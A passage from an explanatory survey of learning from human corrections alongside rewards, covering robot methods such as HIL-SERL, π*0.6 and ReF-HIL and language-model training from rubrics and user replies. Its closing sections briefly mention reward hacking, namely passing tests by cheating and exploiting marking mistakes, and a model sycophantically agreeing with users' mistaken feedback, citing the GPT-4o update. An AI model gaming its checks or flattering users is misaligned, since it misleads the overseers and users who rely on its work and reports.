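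They tested it on simulated billiards and on a four-legged robot that had to reach a goal without collisions. In billiards, 500 to 1,000 corrections cut the number of training steps by about a third, while the same gain took five times as many good-or-bad labels. The robot learned almost nothing from its sparse reward alone. It needed 350 to 500 corrections, or nearly ten times as many good-or-bad labels. Only 50 to 100 demonstrations were needed.

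Programs supplied the feedback in these comparisons. The researchers also gave 500 corrections themselves in under 40 minutes, and the resulting policy steered a real robot through obstacle courses with few collisions.

The network can also adjust a policy after training, with the correction overriding what the agent learned from reward. This method suits small adjustments better than new strategies. Rotating the robot's laser readings by 15 degrees lowered its success rate from 93% to 72%, and 500 corrections brought it back to 82%. But in a very different building, corrections of any size reduced success from 68% to 61% and raised collisions from 4% to 21%.

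### Taking over a robot's controls

An operator can also correct a robot by taking over its controls. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced HIL-SERL, which trained robot arms to insert memory cards, assemble a shelf and fit a timing belt.

For each task, an operator spends about five minutes collecting examples of success and failure. These are used to train a network that recognises success, and its output serves as the reward. The operator then records 20 to 30 demonstrations. During practice, the operator watches and takes over with a 3D mouse when the robot gets stuck or seems about to fail.

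Half of each training batch comes from the demonstrations and from the corrections a person makes by taking control of the robot. The algorithm uses the reward to estimate the value of these human actions, as it does for the robot's own actions, rather than simply copying them. The robot can therefore drop a clumsy correction when it finds something better.

After training with HIL-SERL, the robots succeeded in every test without human help. Most tasks took 1 to 2.5 hours of training, and the timing belt took 6. An imitation method, given a similar amount of human data on most tasks, succeeded 49.7% of the time. It took 9.6 seconds per task on average, compared with 5.4 for HIL-SERL. Discounting favours quick successes, whereas imitation training doesn't reward a robot for working faster than the human demonstrator.

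Luo, Xu and colleagues also tested three tasks with less human help. Without demonstrations or corrections, the robots never succeeded. With 200 demonstrations but no corrections, they flipped an object in a pan every time, inserted a memory card in 48% of attempts and never fitted a car dashboard.

How people intervene also matters. If an operator often finishes the task for the robot, the algorithm credits the robot's earlier actions with the success and overestimates their value. The researchers advise giving specific corrections and otherwise letting the robot explore.

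### When corrections always count as good

Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, describe how the company Physical Intelligence trained robots to fold laundry, make espresso and assemble boxes. Their policy is a large model that turns camera images and written instructions into movements. It learns in rounds:

1. The robots attempt the task. People label each attempt as a success or failure, and an operator takes over in some attempts.
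2. A second network learns to predict the reward still to come, which is −1 per step with a large penalty for failure. In a successful attempt, this amounts to counting the steps left.
3. The program uses these predictions to estimate the advantage of each action and labels it "positive" or "negative".
4. The policy trains on all the actions along with their labels. At work, it receives the label "positive" and produces the kind of action that goes with it.

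Human corrections always get the label "positive", whatever the second network predicts. The person's judgment therefore overrides the value estimate for those actions, while the success labels determine the rest.

On the espresso and mixed laundry tasks, training on the robots' own attempts more than doubled the number of tasks completed per hour and roughly halved the failures. Box assembly used two rounds of training, each with 600 unassisted attempts and 360 in which a person took over to correct the robot. Corrections were not needed to improve the folding of T-shirts and shorts, where two rounds of 300 unassisted attempts raised the number of items folded per hour by 50%. People still had to label the attempts and reset the scene. Amin and colleagues see corrections as a way to fix large mistakes, not to refine details such as speed.

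Researchers disagree on whether every human correction should be treated as good. *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026) does this for a humanoid robot that works in shops. *ROVE* (2026) does not, because people who control a humanoid's whole body and hands often hesitate or make mistakes. It learns a value function to separate the useful parts of human takeovers from the poor ones, and it outperformed other methods that learn from experience.

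### Human guidance in the value estimate

*ReF-HIL* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses human actions to guide the robot's value estimates. The program learns the value of a human-like action from successful demonstrations and takeovers, and penalises the robot for valuing that action any lower. It also lowers the estimated values of up to ten robot actions just before each takeover. Finally, it defines a neighbourhood of actions similar to the human ones. The robot chooses the action with the highest estimated value in this neighbourhood, and every action outside it counts as worse than the human-like one.

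They compared ReF-HIL with HIL-SERL and HG-DAgger, the imitation method that HIL-SERL had beaten. All three started with the same 20 demonstrations and received human corrections during practice:

| Task | HG-DAgger | HIL-SERL | ReF-HIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push a block into place | 87% | 17% | 100% |
| Unscrew a cap | 77% | 2% | 100% |
| Fit a gear | 38% | 7% | 95% |
| Insert a plug | 5% | 0% | 92% |
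| Route two cables | 5% | 0% | 95% |

ReF-HIL reached 90% success after 18 to 63 minutes of active training. The other two methods ranked in the opposite order from the 2024 result. Luo, Wang and colleagues adapted both to their own robot, and the original HIL-SERL runs often lasted longer, so neither study shows which method is better in general.

Guidance that helps early can hinder learning later. When the researchers added a constant pull towards the human-like action, even inside the neighbourhood, success at cable routing after about 70 minutes was 45% instead of 90%, though each figure comes from a single training run. Removing the neighbourhood reduced success on four tasks but raised it from 95% to 100% on the gear task.

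All these methods still need an operator's attention. In *BEE* (2026), each method gets 90 attempts per real-world task, and an operator monitors the robot during online training. *ALOE* (2026) reports frequent takeovers at first and fewer as the policy improves. *UniIntervene*, the predecessor of *UniIntervene++*, trains a model to detect when the robot is making no progress and correct it. The robot then succeeded more often and needed substantially fewer human interventions, which suggests that much of an operator's work is rescuing stuck robots. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) uses no new demonstrations or corrections and instead has 96 robots share their successes and failures.

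### Tests and preferences in language models

Developers of language models often use environment rewards and human feedback for different types of request, so the two signals rarely conflict. In the last stage of training DeepSeek-R1, Guo and colleagues used automatic checks for maths, code and logic, and learned reward models for general requests. Scores on two tests of general helpfulness, judged by language models, rose by about 25 and 17 points, while maths and code scores changed little.

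Performance and readability did conflict in the model's written reasoning, which sometimes mixed languages and was hard to read. Guo and colleagues added a reward for keeping to one language. This lowered performance slightly, but they kept the reward because it made the reasoning easier to read.

When both signals apply to the same answer, the formula that combines them determines which one has more influence. Suppose program A passes its tests and earns 1 point, plus 0.2 from a model of human preferences. Program B fails and earns 0, plus 1.5 from the preference model for its pleasant style. If the developer adds the scores, B ranks higher, with 1.5 to A's 1.2. If the preference score counts only after a pass, A ranks higher, with 1.2 to B's 0. The second rule stops style from compensating for failure, but a program that passes by cheating on the tests still earns both rewards.

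Rubrics bring human judgement into the reward before the agent has answered. An expert lists what a good answer should contain and gives each item a number of points, and a language model checks the agent's answer against the list. For a question about chest pain, a doctor might give 5 points for advising an emergency call, 2 for asking about other symptoms and 1 for plain language. An answer that doesn't advise the call would earn at most 3 of the 8 points. The doctor writes the list once, and the language model can apply it to thousands of attempts. But the agent gains nothing from qualities that the doctor left out, and it may exploit mistakes in the marking, as it can with a reward model.

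### Learning from users' replies

Users of a deployed product often say what was wrong with an answer without being asked to rate it. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) turns these replies into training data. If a user responds to a summary with "too long", the method gives the model that reply as context to determine how it would have answered with that information. Training then moves the model's original behaviour towards this hindsight version. The method needs no ratings, preference labels or reward model.

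Training on real conversations from the WildChat collection improved alignment and instruction following on standard tests without reducing other abilities. The conversations were already recorded, so the result does not show what happens when users react to a model that keeps changing in response to them. OpenAI's update to GPT-4o showed how training on live users' approval can go wrong.

This method also has no environment reward to counter a user's mistaken feedback. If someone wrongly insists that a correct answer is false, the hindsight version may agree. Developers could check factual or mathematical answers separately before training on such replies, but many conversations have no answer that a program can check. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) proposes learning selectively, with different updates for different kinds of feedback. *Learning through Discernment* (2026)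 examines when a small language model learns from user feedback during deployment and when it gets worse.
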